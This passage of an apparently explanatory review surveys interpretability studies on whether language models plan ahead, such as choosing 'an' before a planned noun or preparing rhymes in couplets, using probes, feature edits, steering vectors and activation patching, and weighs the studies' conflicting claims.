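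A successful probe is not enough to meet even the forward condition. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal, and trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which of four animals would appear. In Llama-3 8B, the probes had F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, so the token had little control over which animal appeared. The model may have taken the choice of animal from the rest of the prompt, which the patch left unchanged.

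### "An" before "accountant"

The simplest case of backward planning involves a single word. As in Olah's astronomer example, a model should write "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is" because the next noun is "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen had a language model write descriptions of professions and objects, then filtered them by hand and rewrote some. Of the 458 final descriptions, 105 require "an" and the rest require "a". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion (B) parameters. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest never wrote "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and the 14B model did in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

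In a second task, the model had to work out how many animals remained after some had left, and choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. The smaller models produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the correct number after the wrong verb, so they did not fail merely because they didn't know the answer.

To see how the larger models chose the article, the researchers used per-layer transcoders, a simpler relative of the CLT, and traced attribution graphs back from the output. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active on the word "is", before the model had written either the article or the noun. They activated features that promote words beginning with "acc" and features that promote "an".

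The researchers then edited these planning features, which they had selected automatically for being active on the last word of the prompt and for either promoting the planned noun or responding mainly to texts containing it. They set the features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied their activations by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

When the correct article was "an", ablation lowered its probability and boosting raised it considerably. Neither edit had much effect when the correct article was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the model's default, because the model then needs information about the noun only to override it. As a control, the researchers edited the same number of randomly chosen active features. Ablating those occasionally lowered the probability of the correct article, but boosting them did not raise it.

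Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they must have at least part of the connection between the planned noun and its article. When these models failed, they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded. The two smallest models rarely had any. Size therefore seems to affect both whether a model has a plan and whether it activates the plan strongly enough.

### Could a simpler mechanism choose the article?

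A feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" directly, because its output vector resembles the one for "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the edits with all other features frozen, which left only the direct effect. The ablations did less harm, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore passes through intermediate features, including the ones that promote "an".

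The model might also have stored "an accountant" as a single phrase. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the edits had similar effects in the counting task, where the model chooses "is" because the number will be 1. A model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog left" as a unit. This is a good reply, although the planned word again immediately follows the word it affects.

The mechanism is also far from general. In Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, none wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it. The researchers found few planning features there, and editing them had little effect. They had more success in Chinese, which places a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In a test of only ten sentences, replacing one noun's features with another's produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases,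 generally more often in larger models.

### Moving the rhyme in 985 couplets

An article is only one word, but a model can use a whole line to prepare for a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics, then asked the five smaller models to write the second lines. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting near rhymes, which share only a vowel.

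The attribution graphs differed from those for Claude. In one couplet, the first line ends in "stayed" and the 14B model's second line is "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of a plan when it began this line. About halfway through, features that signal that a line is about to end became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. That attention brought over features for the "-ayed" sound, which later promoted "laid".

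Editing the models' features supported this account. Near the start of the second line, the researchers boosted the features for an approaching line ending, and all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. When they suppressed those features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time, although their lines remained fluent.

To change the rhyme, the researchers edited the features for its sound at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and added the rhyme features of a randomly chosen couplet with a different rhyme, at seven times their original activation. The edit worked mainly in the 8B and 14B models, which produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% counting near rhymes. The best model rhymed only 60% of the time without any edit, so this is good evidence of forward planning, at least for the sound of the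 last word.

The edit also changed the words before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many opening tokens each edited line shared with the original. In the 8B and 14B models, the edited lines diverged from the originals sooner than randomly resampled lines did. A researcher who checked only whether the earlier words changed could have concluded that the models planned backward.

### Did the new words suit the new rhyme?

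Backward planning requires the model to choose earlier words that fit the planned one. To test whether it does, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the edited lines, then had the model fill in the missing word with and without steering.

| Words before the gap | Steering while filling the gap | Rhyme tested | How often the model reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited line | Towards the new rhyme | New | About as often as with the original line |
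| Original line | Towards the new rhyme | New | About as often as with the edited line |
| Edited line | None | Original | Near 60% |
| Original line | None | Original | Near 100% |

Suppose the edit changes the target rhyme from "-ayed" to "-ight". A line that leads up to the new rhyme might begin "Hope flickers in the dead of", which suits "night" but not "laid". The steered model should then be more likely to produce the new rhyme after these words than after "Hope flickers where the shadows". Without steering, the model would still need to rhyme with "stayed" at the end of the first line, but few words that do so fit after "in the dead of".

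Neither effect appeared clearly. The steered model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either beginning. Without steering, the model still returned to the original rhyme about 60% of the time when completing a line begun under the influence of a different one. The new words evidently left the old rhyme available in most cases and were not noticeably better suited to the new ending.

The drop from near 100% to near 60% is weak evidence that the edited lines suited the original rhyme less well, because the researchers tested only couplets that the model had originally rhymed. Its success with the original lines was therefore almost guaranteed. The 14B model's usual rate of 60% is a more useful comparison, and by that standard the edited words did little to hinder the original rhyme.

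The test also has less to detect when a model plans a sound rather than a word. Many nouns, verbs and adjectives end in "-ayed" or "-ade", so most lines can end in one of them without preparation. In Claude, the features at the newline represented "rabbit" itself, and a line needs more preparation to end in that specific word. The Qwen result may therefore mean that these models had not chosen a word by the end of the first line, rather than that they were unable to write towards one. Lindsey and colleagues did not report the same test on Claude, so the two results are not directly comparable.

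Other studies disagree about how common such planning is. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that Qwen3 models up to 32B depend on the first line's last word throughout the second line. Maar and colleagues, however, call implicit planning a universal mechanism in models with 1B parameters or more.

### Writing towards a word in prose

Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific upcoming word in a small minority of couplets. A "night" feature, for example, was active before the model wrote "in the night". To test whether such features also shape the words before the planned one in ordinary prose, they boosted the features to three, five or seven times their original activation while models continued fragments of children's stories.

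In one unedited continuation, a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "night" feature boosted, she "saw a cat in the night". Boosting a "dream" feature produced phrases such as "a recurring dream". In both cases, the model added words that led up to the target word.

A continuation counted as a success if it contained the target word, was coherent up to that word, and had earlier words adapted to fit it. Larger models did better, but even the 14B model met all three requirements in only about 10% of cases. The researchers judged adaptation. Another language model judged coherence, and its judgments matched the researchers' on 80% of a sample.

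"In the night" is also a common phrase. The edit may have made the model more likely to produce a familiar sequence ending in "night", without the model representing why it needed those words. Hanna and Ameisen suggest something similar, and call their uncertainty about these features "rather high". At most, the prose experiment shows planning over a few words.

### Planning and improvisation in code

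Researchers can also look for backward planning in code, where an early choice in a line often makes sense only in light of a later one. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features.

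The researchers classify a feature as planning for a later token if it meets two criteria. The first, which they call future-token encoding, is that the feature's output direction promotes that token. To test this, they multiply the direction by the matrix that produces the model's logits and check whether the token is among the highest-scoring ones. The second, precursor influence, is that steering against the feature's direction at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the planned token, and removes the planned token from the output. If a feature encodes the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token, the model is improvising.

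Testing every feature would be impractical, because a single 100-token prompt would require roughly 42 million tests in a model with 26 layers and about 16,000 features per layer. The pipeline therefore starts with the features that explain the model's next token, keeping enough of them to recover at least 60% of the original prediction. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position. It then keeps those that encode a later token, groups the ones that point to the same token, and suppresses each group at several strengths. For the groups that pass, it works backwards to find the earliest position where the plan has an effect. A separate check looks for features that matter only just before the later token.

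The researchers set aside cases where the later token already appeared in the prompt, since the model might just be copying it. They also set aside cases where steering produced nonsense. In one of these, suppressing a minus sign made the model write a long string of stray quotation marks.

### What suppressing a later token did to the code

Nainani and colleagues took 60 tasks from MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, that the instruction-tuned model could solve. One task was to sort pairs by their second element. The model had written `return sorted(marks` and would normally continue with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where 1 selects the second element because Python counts from zero. When the researchers suppressed features for "1" before the comma, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program sorted the pairs by the wrong element.

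In another task, the model had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. It began its code with `digits.sort()`. Suppressing features for "sort" before the model wrote "digits" made it start a different program, which looked for the largest single digit and failed the tests.

These edits change an earlier token in a way that makes sense given the later one, but the criteria are easier to meet than they may appear. Once the next token changes, the rest of the program often changes too. In the sorting task, for instance, closing the bracket leaves no place for the "1", whatever caused the model to close it. The researchers also report no control that subtracted random directions of the same size. And unlike Hanna and Ameisen's test, precursor influence does not require the original words to suit the planned token better than the replacements do, so edited lines like those in the Qwen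 couplets could pass.

The pipeline classified 13 of the 60 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. If the labels were unrelated to whether the base model failed, all six failures would be on planning tasks only about 1% of the time. But the planning tasks may be harder, so the difference does not show that the base model failed because it planned badly.

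Two of the failures give more direct evidence. In a task on tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid, both versions had features for the "2" in the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The base model also had features for a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. In the digits task, the base model had features for "max" and never sorted the list. Suppressing the "sort" plan in the instruction-tuned model caused the same kind of failure. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refined plans the base model could already form. These two cases support that view, but they do not show how often it holds. Also, the SAEs came from the base model, so they may have represented the instruction-tuned model less accurately.

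Nainani and colleagues also gave the instruction-tuned model the couplet about the carrot, the same prompt that had revealed a planned word in Claude. This much weaker model continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria at any word before "habit". Features for sounds and for compulsion, such as "had to grab", seemed to combine late in the line to select "habit". Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the researchers classified the line as improvised. However, the search would have missed any plan that had no corresponding SAE feature.

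### Decoding and steering events in a story

A plan for a story need not specify any particular word. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked instead for information about upcoming events. They had four open-weight models with 24B to 32B parameters write 500 stories each, from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model identified 23,355 events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world, with more than one label allowed. Three people checked the events in 30 of the stories, and a majority accepted 92% of them.

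The researchers trained probes on activations at the end of each event to predict the types of later events. They measured average precision, for which the maximum is 1 and a constant guess scores the share of events that have the label. For the next event, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.75, or 0.19 to 0.28 above a constant guess. They still scored above a constant guess at least four events ahead in every model.

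However, a reader can also predict something about later events from the story so far. Jung and colleagues therefore trained similar predictors on a separate model's numerical summaries of the preceding text. The probes beat these predictors by 0.04 to 0.09 for the next event, but not reliably for any event after that. Much of the apparent foresight could come from information already in the text, such as an unresolved quarrel that makes a confrontation likely.

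The researchers then steered two of the models with the probe's direction for changes between characters. With OLMo-3.1-32B, they generated 100 stories per condition, applying the vector at the end of the prompt and at every token the model wrote. At 16 times the direction's normal spread in the activations, adding the vector raised the share of these social events by 17.13 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.36 points. The average number of social events per story rose from 3.61 to 4.61 when the vector was added and fell to 1.44 when it was subtracted. A random vector of the same size lowered the share by 6.58 points, so the effect depended on the vector's direction as well as its size.

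In Gemma-4-31B, the probes predicted social events even better relative to a constant guess, but steering did not control these events. Weak edits had no reliable effect. At eight times the normal spread, adding and subtracting the vector both reduced the share of social events, and most of the stories degenerated. At 16 times, every story degenerated. Jung and colleagues could not tell whether steering worked in only one of the two models because the models differ or because of the choice of layer and steering method.

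Even in OLMo, the edit did not test a plan for a particular event. The researchers applied the vector at every token, so it could have made the model more likely to write about relationships at each point without representing any later event. It also reduced the share of the other two kinds of event. To meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, an edit at one point in the story would have to produce a chosen later event and change the scenes before that event so that they lead up to it.

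## Moving the rhyme in open-weight models

Training a CLT takes days on a high-end graphics processor, even for a model of modest size, so two groups used methods that need less computation to look for planned rhymes in open-weight models. Their conclusions, both from 2026, seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models with 1B to 32B parameters and called implicit planning (planning in a model's activations rather than in its written output) "a universal mechanism". In *Where's the Plan?*, a workshop paper, Ma and Rui patched 14 models with 0.6B to 70B parameters. The rhyme depended on information at the newline, where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in only one of the 14, Gemma-3-27B.

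The two groups' measurements mostly agree. Both groups could change the rhyme in almost every model by editing the activations at the last word of the first line, but in very few models by editing those at the newline after it. The groups disagree about whether an edit at the last word changes a plan.

### A steering vector made from averages

Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "night", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to build steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. To move the rhyme from family A to family B, they recorded the residual stream h at the same token and layer in both sets of lines and took the difference between the averages:

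v = 1.5 × (average h for lines ending in B − average h for lines ending in A)

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual lines. Without the multiplier, adding the vector would move the average activation for family A exactly onto the average for family B. The researchers found that a slightly larger shift worked more consistently, so they used a multiplier of 1.5 for every model.

They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline. For each model and pair of families, they tried every layer at both positions and kept the layer and position that worked best.

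For example, given the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma-2-9B tends to end the next line with "enduring every trick". When steered towards words that rhyme with "pain", it tends to write "enduring sun and rain" instead. Steering changes the last word and also replaces "every" with "sun and".

To measure forward planning, the researchers sampled 50 second lines for each test line and counted how many ended in the target rhyme family. To measure backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the unsteered model fill in the missing word. For example, "And stood for years, enduring sun and" suggests "rain" even without the first line. If the new word belongs to the target family more often than chance, the earlier words must favour that rhyme. They estimated chance from how often words from the other families appeared.

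### Results for rhymes

With the best edit, nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed correctly without steering. The rate was substantially lower only in the base versions of Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering.

In all 23 models, the regenerated word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. When the line was written under steering, the regenerated word belonged to the new family about as often as it had belonged to the original family without steering. Larger models and instruction-tuned versions generally scored higher.

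This is a clearer backward effect than Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3 couplets, probably in part because Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second line could indicate a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place while the model filled the gap, so the model could still look up the original rhyme.

However, those words can also favour a rhyme because of their topic. A first line that ends in "night" often describes a dark scene, and a second line that continues the scene may end in "light" or "night" even if the model ignored rhyme when writing it. Steering reduces this problem because the first line still comes from the old family, but the vector may carry some of the new family's typical subject matter as well as its sound. Maar and colleagues replaced the training lines for some families because too many ended in the same word, which should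 limit the effect but not remove it.

They also measured where in the line steering began to matter. At each token, they compared the unsteered probabilities p with the steered probabilities q using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t, and the result is zero when the two distributions are identical. The researchers counted the tokens at which the divergence exceeded 1 and, separately, those at which the most likely next token changed. In one line by Gemma-3-27B, steering from rhymes with "-ee" to rhymes with "-ight" changed the most likely word after "Now" from "it" to "all", so the new rhyme already affected the second word. Larger models had more such changes, but the changes did not start much earlier in the line than in small models.

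### Articles and verbs in answers

Maar and colleagues used the same method on questions with one-noun answers. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale", and built vectors from 13 questions that suggested each noun without naming it. They tried adding the vector at the last word of the question, at the question mark or at the newline after it. The last word usually worked best, but the question mark worked better for Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions, which either noun can answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

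Steering towards a noun made it more frequent in the answers. When a question strongly suggested the other noun, though, the new noun still appeared much less often than it did in answers to questions that suggested it. The articles shifted as expected in all 23 models, even though the article comes before the noun. For instance, steering from "elephant" towards "whale" made "an" rarer and "a" more common.

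The two smallest models that Hanna and Ameisen tested, with 0.6B and 1.7B parameters, never wrote "an". Maar and colleagues later used easier questions. They kept a suggestive question only if at least two of three small models had answered it correctly, and they began each prompt with two worked examples, one of which had the answer "an airplane". A small model may therefore be able to use a coming noun to choose the article before it when the noun is obvious and the prompt shows the format.

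A harder task gave mixed results. Gemma-3-27B read questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. At the question mark, the researchers steered the model from questions with the answer 3 towards questions with the answer 1, and vice versa.

When the right answer was 3, steering changed the verb to "is" in 9.4% of cases and the number to "1" in 9.0%. The keys question was an outlier, with "is" in 93% of answers and "1" in 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the vector must have carried information about the number as well as the verb.

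When the right answer was 1, steering changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the answer to 3. In this direction, the vector apparently changed grammatical number but not the planned answer. The evidence for a planned number therefore comes from a small share of cases in the other direction.

### Vectors of different lengths

Maar and colleagues multiplied every steering vector by 1.5, but the vectors' norms differed between models. Jacopin repeated the rhyme steering in three of the 23 models and reported that the norm varied tenfold across architectures. His figures are 4.0 for Llama-3.2 1B, 11.5 for Llama-3.2 3B and 116.1 for Gemma-2-2B, a 29-fold range. After multiplication by 1.5, the edits have norms of 6, 17 and 174. A higher success rate in one model could therefore result from a stronger edit rather than more planning.

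The effects also differed in direction. Steering lowered Llama-3.2 3B's rhyme rate from 60% to 30%, whereas steering with a multiplier of 1.0 raised Gemma-2-2B's by 20 percentage points. Jacopin found opposite effects even when he matched the total size of the edits, so size alone does not explain the difference.

Raw norms may exaggerate the problem. If one model's residual stream has values ten times as large as another's, a vector ten times as long makes a change of the same relative size. The ratio of the vector's norm to the activation's norm would be a better measure. Jacopin also steered at a fixed layer, 80% of the way through each model, while Maar and colleagues chose the best layer for each model.

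His criticism weakens rankings of models by how well steering works, including some of the evidence that planning increases with model size. It does not affect the regeneration test on unsteered lines, which uses no steering vector. Patching also avoids the problem, because it needs no multiplier and inserts an activation that the same model produced.

### Reading the rhyme at the newline

Ma and Rui call a representation "planning-compatible" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme much better from it than from representations at other positions. They call a position a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its activation redirects the rhyme.

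They took 1,200 couplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed most or all of each second line, and let each model write its own ending. They trained probes on 1,000 of these couplets to predict the model's rhyme word, and tested them on the other 200. In the largest model of each family, the probe at the newline was clearly more accurate than the probe at the next token. In Gemma-3, the accuracy gap grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8B parameters, the 95% intervals for the gap included zero.

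The rhyme word came eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting a token eight places ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. Something about the couplet evidently makes the distant word predictable, but it need not be a plan. A newline activation that encoded only the sound of the preceding word, "fright", would still help a probe predict "night". Ma and Rui raise this objection themselves, and they turned to patching to test whether the model used the information.

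### Patching the last word and the newline

Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They ran the model on the "fear" prompt, copied an activation into the run on the "fright" prompt, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The other pairs also used words close in meaning, such as "grief" and "pain", or "doom" and "dread". A patch therefore changed the sound much more than the topic, which makes this a cleaner comparison than steering with vectors built from different sets of lines.

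They drew 20 samples for each pair, layer and position. They also patched all the layers at once, with these results for some of the models:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 42% (33 to 52) | 7% (3 to 14) |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% (67 to 83) | 1% (0 to 5) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% (83 to 94) | 0% (0 to 4) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% (77 to 91) | 67% (57 to 75) |
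| Llama-3 8B | 79% (70 to 86) | 0% (0 to 4) |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% (66 to 82) | 2% (1 to 7) |

The 95% intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because they treat the 100 samples as independent even though the samples come from only five prompt pairs. The gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for this to matter much.

When the researchers patched one layer at a time, the newline patch in Gemma-3-27B worked best at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the new rhyme. The interval, which allows for the five pairs, is 48% to 78%, and the rates for single pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. In every other model, the interval for the best newline patch went no higher than 21%.

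As controls, the researchers replaced the last word's activation with zeros or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. The new rhyme then almost never appeared, so disturbing that token is not enough to produce it. In Gemma, which has a separate token for the comma before the newline, patching the comma also had almost no effect.

The prompts apparently also supplied the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". If so, the experiment measured whether the patch changed the rhyme but could not detect a change in how the line began.

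### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word redirected the rhyme and patching the newline did not. Around layer 30, the effect of patching the last word dropped sharply and the effect of patching the newline rose, which Ma and Rui call a handoff. An edited last word can pass its new sound to the newline before the handoff, but afterwards the newline already has the old sound. In Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B, patching the last word worked at every layer and patching the newline never did, so those models seem to draw on the last word directly throughout the second line.

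Attention heads must carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline. The researchers ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the newline attended to the last word. The top head, in layer 30, gave that word about 99% of its attention. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none. Copying the outputs of the top five heads at the newline from the "fear" run switched 46% of lines to the new rhyme.

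That patch could also carry information from elsewhere in the "fear" run. To isolate the route from the last word, the researchers used two-stage path patching:

1. They ran the "fright" prompt, replaced only the last word's activation with the one from "fear", and recorded what the five heads then wrote to the newline.
2. They ran the original "fright" prompt again, left the last word alone, and inserted only those recorded outputs at the newline.

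In the second run, the last word still encodes "fright", and information about "fear" can enter only through the five heads. Even so, 57% of lines took the new rhyme, compared with 63% when the whole residual stream at the newline was replaced, so the five heads reproduced about 90% of the full effect. Patching random sets of heads or the MLP layers had no effect.

The more restricted patch unexpectedly worked better than the simple one (57% against 46%), but with five prompt pairs the difference may be noise. The interval for the 90% figure extends beyond 100%. The researchers also chose five heads using the same results, where the rate peaked at five heads and fell to 32% with 15, so new prompts might give a somewhat different set. The evidence that a few heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information is stronger than the evidence for the exact percentage.

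Ma and Rui checked the position result with steering vectors like those of Maar and colleagues. They built the vectors from 100 lines for each of ten rhyme families. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the newline in layers 30 to 40 produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. It had no clear effect in Qwen-3 32B or Llama-3.1 70B. The difference between the two papers therefore doesn't come from one group steering and the other patching.

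Maar and colleagues had found the same pattern, with steering the newline having a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2. Size cannot be the only cause, because the older and smaller Gemma-2-9B has a newline effect that Gemma-3-12B lacks.

Maar and colleagues also examined the later half of the route in Gemma-2-9B. While the model writes the second line, two heads in layers 30 and 31 attend to the first line's last word and newline. The researchers steered the newline in four couplets, recorded the two heads' outputs partway through the second line, and inserted them into unsteered runs. This recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the old and new continuations. The heads attended to the same two tokens throughout the second line but affected the next word mainly towards the end of the line.

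### Does editing the last word change a plan?

A model could write its second line without regard to rhyme until the final word, then attend back to the end of the first line, find "brick", and choose "trick". If a researcher edited the activation at "brick" to resemble "pain", this model would end its line with "rain". The edit would have changed the model's representation of the prompt rather than a plan, since the model had none.

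The problem is hard to avoid with rhyme families, because the last word and the planned rhyme share the same sound. Any network that represents how "brick" sounds therefore represents, at that token, a property of the word it will produce later. That satisfies Maar and colleagues' definition of forward planning, which requires only that an earlier position encode properties of the later word. In most models, their steering worked on the last word in the lower layers, where the activation is probably still close to the word itself. Some of Ma and Rui's successful last-word patches were also in the first few layers, where swapping "dark" for "night" is almost the same as changing the prompt.

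Editing the newline is a stricter test because a newline has no sound. If changing its activation changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme there before writing the second line and used it afterwards. A model that improvised its rhyme at the end of the line would fail this test, and so do most of the models studied.

Two findings by Maar and colleagues suggest that, in the models where the newline matters, it holds information used for the next line, not only a record of how the last line ended. In Gemma-2-9B, a sparse autoencoder feature for words that rhyme with "night" tends to be active on such a word at the end of the first line and on the newline after it. The feature is not active on the newline after the second line, when the couplet needs no further rhyme. A similar feature in Llama-3.1 8B, where steering the newline does not work, is not active on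 newlines.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the newline when nobody has edited it, which Ma and Rui left open. They blocked attention to the last word, the newline or both in Gemma-3-27B. The model still rhymed well with either one available, but not with both blocked, and it scored highest on regeneration when it had both. The newline's ordinary activation is therefore enough to guide the rhyme, but the model can also rhyme without it. The last word may act as a backup, which would explain why patching the newline does not fully control the rhyme.

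Steering between two words that rhyme with each other can help test whether a model has planned a particular word or only remembers the rhyme's sound. Maar and colleagues tried this with "night" and "light" after a first line ending in "tight". Steering at the newline changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. Both words fit the remembered sound equally well, so that sound cannot explain the change. But the experiment used a single test prompt and vectors from a handful of lines, and those vectors could have represented a darker or brighter scene instead of a planned word. The weak effect in the smaller model suggests that it mostly represents the rhyme's sound at the newline, not a particular word.

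The regeneration test is the best evidence that the other models plan. Their second lines contain words that favour the right rhyme, whereas the imagined improviser's lines would favour it only through their topic. The models could prepare for the rhyme without storing a separate plan at the newline, by attending to the last word of the first line at every step and preferring words that lead towards a rhyme with it. They might also form a plan partway through the second line. Ma and Rui never obtained the new rhyme by patching tokens after the newline, but they tried only a few positions.

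Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. Nainani and colleagues required features for a particular later word to change the words before it, and they classified the carrot couplet in Gemma-2-2B as improvised. Maar and colleagues report planning in 23 models, including Gemma-2-2B. The claim that planning is universal in models with at least 1B parameters is defensible if planning means that the coming rhyme influences earlier words. If planning requires the model to store a representation before it begins the line and then use it, these two studies support the claim only for Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

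## Steering the line break in small models

Maar and colleagues, like Ma and Rui, changed rhymes in open-weight models by editing whole activations. Jacopin instead repeated the feature edit from Claude 3.5 Haiku on small open models, applying it at one token after another. In April 2026, he reported the first independent replication of Anthropic's result in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* By September, he had concluded in *Planning or Improvisation?* that he had reproduced the shape of the result but not its mechanism.

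The September paper divides the finding in Claude into three claims:

- The edit works at only one token.
- That token is the newline before the line, several words ahead of the rhyme.
- Features for the planned word are active at the newline before the model writes the line.

An edit that works at only one token is compatible with improvisation, since an edit to an improvising model would work only just before the rhyme. The evidence for planning in Claude came from where the edit worked and from the features Lindsey and colleagues found there.

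### The token next to the rhyme

Jacopin tested four models with between 0.6B and 2.6B parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen3 models. He used six open CLTs in all and ran the main test on seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme. His prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth reads "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed features for "-out" words, injected a feature for "around", and measured the probability of "around" as the next word. Because Lindsey and colleagues had not documented how strongly they steered, he tried eight strengths at every token.

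In six of the seven combinations, the edit worked only at the last token of the prompt, and in the seventh only at the token before it. Editing the three newlines in each poem had no effect at any strength. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 earlier sweeps that used other prompts and other injected words. The edit had a detectable effect in 247 of them, always at the last token.

The April paper had already reported this pattern for Gemma and Llama. Jacopin called the last token the "planning site" and noted that Anthropic's site was the newline, but he treated the difference as a shorter gap between the decision and the output. The difference undermines the replication because an edit right next to the rhyme can change the output without changing a plan.

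The April paper also compared two figures that measure different things. In 70% of its Gemma sweeps, the injected word's probability peaked at the last token. Jacopin said this matched Anthropic's figure of about 70%, but that figure was the share of trials in which Claude ended its line with the injected word. Many of the Gemma peaks were too small to change the text, and the injected word reached a probability of 10% in only nine of the 136 sweeps.

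### Random features at the same token

A reviewer of an earlier version of the September paper suggested that any edit might simply have the most influence at the last token. The model computes the next word directly from the activations at that token, whereas an edit at any earlier token can affect that word only through attention.

Jacopin tested this by injecting random CLT features from the same layer, ten for each of three combinations. For each random feature, he measured the probability of the word that the feature itself most strongly promotes. When a random feature had an effect, it was at the last token, as with the rhyme features. This happened in all ten draws for Gemma, nine for Llama and six for Qwen. The size of the effect was very different, though:

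| Model | Injected word, no edit | Injected word, best edit | Highest probability from a random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.000005% | 48% | 0.0004% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0001% | 85% | 0.29% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16,000 features per layer | 0.00003% | 0.9% | 0.23% |

The location of the effect is therefore not evidence that the model chooses its rhyme there. The rhyme features in Gemma and Llama do have a specific effect, because they raise their word's probability far more than random features do. In Qwen, the advantage is only about fourfold. The other four combinations, all with Qwen models, never raised the injected word's probability above 0.0005%.

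In one of those four, the edit multiplied the probability of the injected word by 157, but that probability was still less than one in 200,000. The choice of injected feature also mattered a great deal. In the Qwen combination in the table, switching to the feature closest to the target word, "myself", raised the best increase from 3.5-fold to nearly 34,000-fold. A study that tested only one feature could have found either a small or a very large effect in the same model.

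### Looking for the planned word

Jacopin also looked for a plan at the newline without editing anything. For one prompt in each combination, he checked every active feature and counted those whose output direction pointed towards the coming rhyme. Apart from tiny differences, these features were no more common at the newlines than in the middle of a line. They made up 0.00% of active features at the newlines and 0.28% at the mid-line tokens in Gemma, and 1.02% and 2.06% in Llama.

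This check exposed an error in the April paper's code, which had read the CLT's input after each layer's MLP instead of before it. Three rhyme features in Gemma had appeared active at the last token with the wrong input, but all three had an activation of exactly zero with the correct one.

The correction changes how the edits should be interpreted. In all seven combinations, the features Jacopin suppressed were silent at the last token. Suppressing an active feature weakens something the model is representing, but giving a silent feature a negative value only adds a vector that pushes against its word. Where the edits worked, they therefore steered the output in two directions at once and did not replace an existing plan.

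### Giving the model a whole line to write

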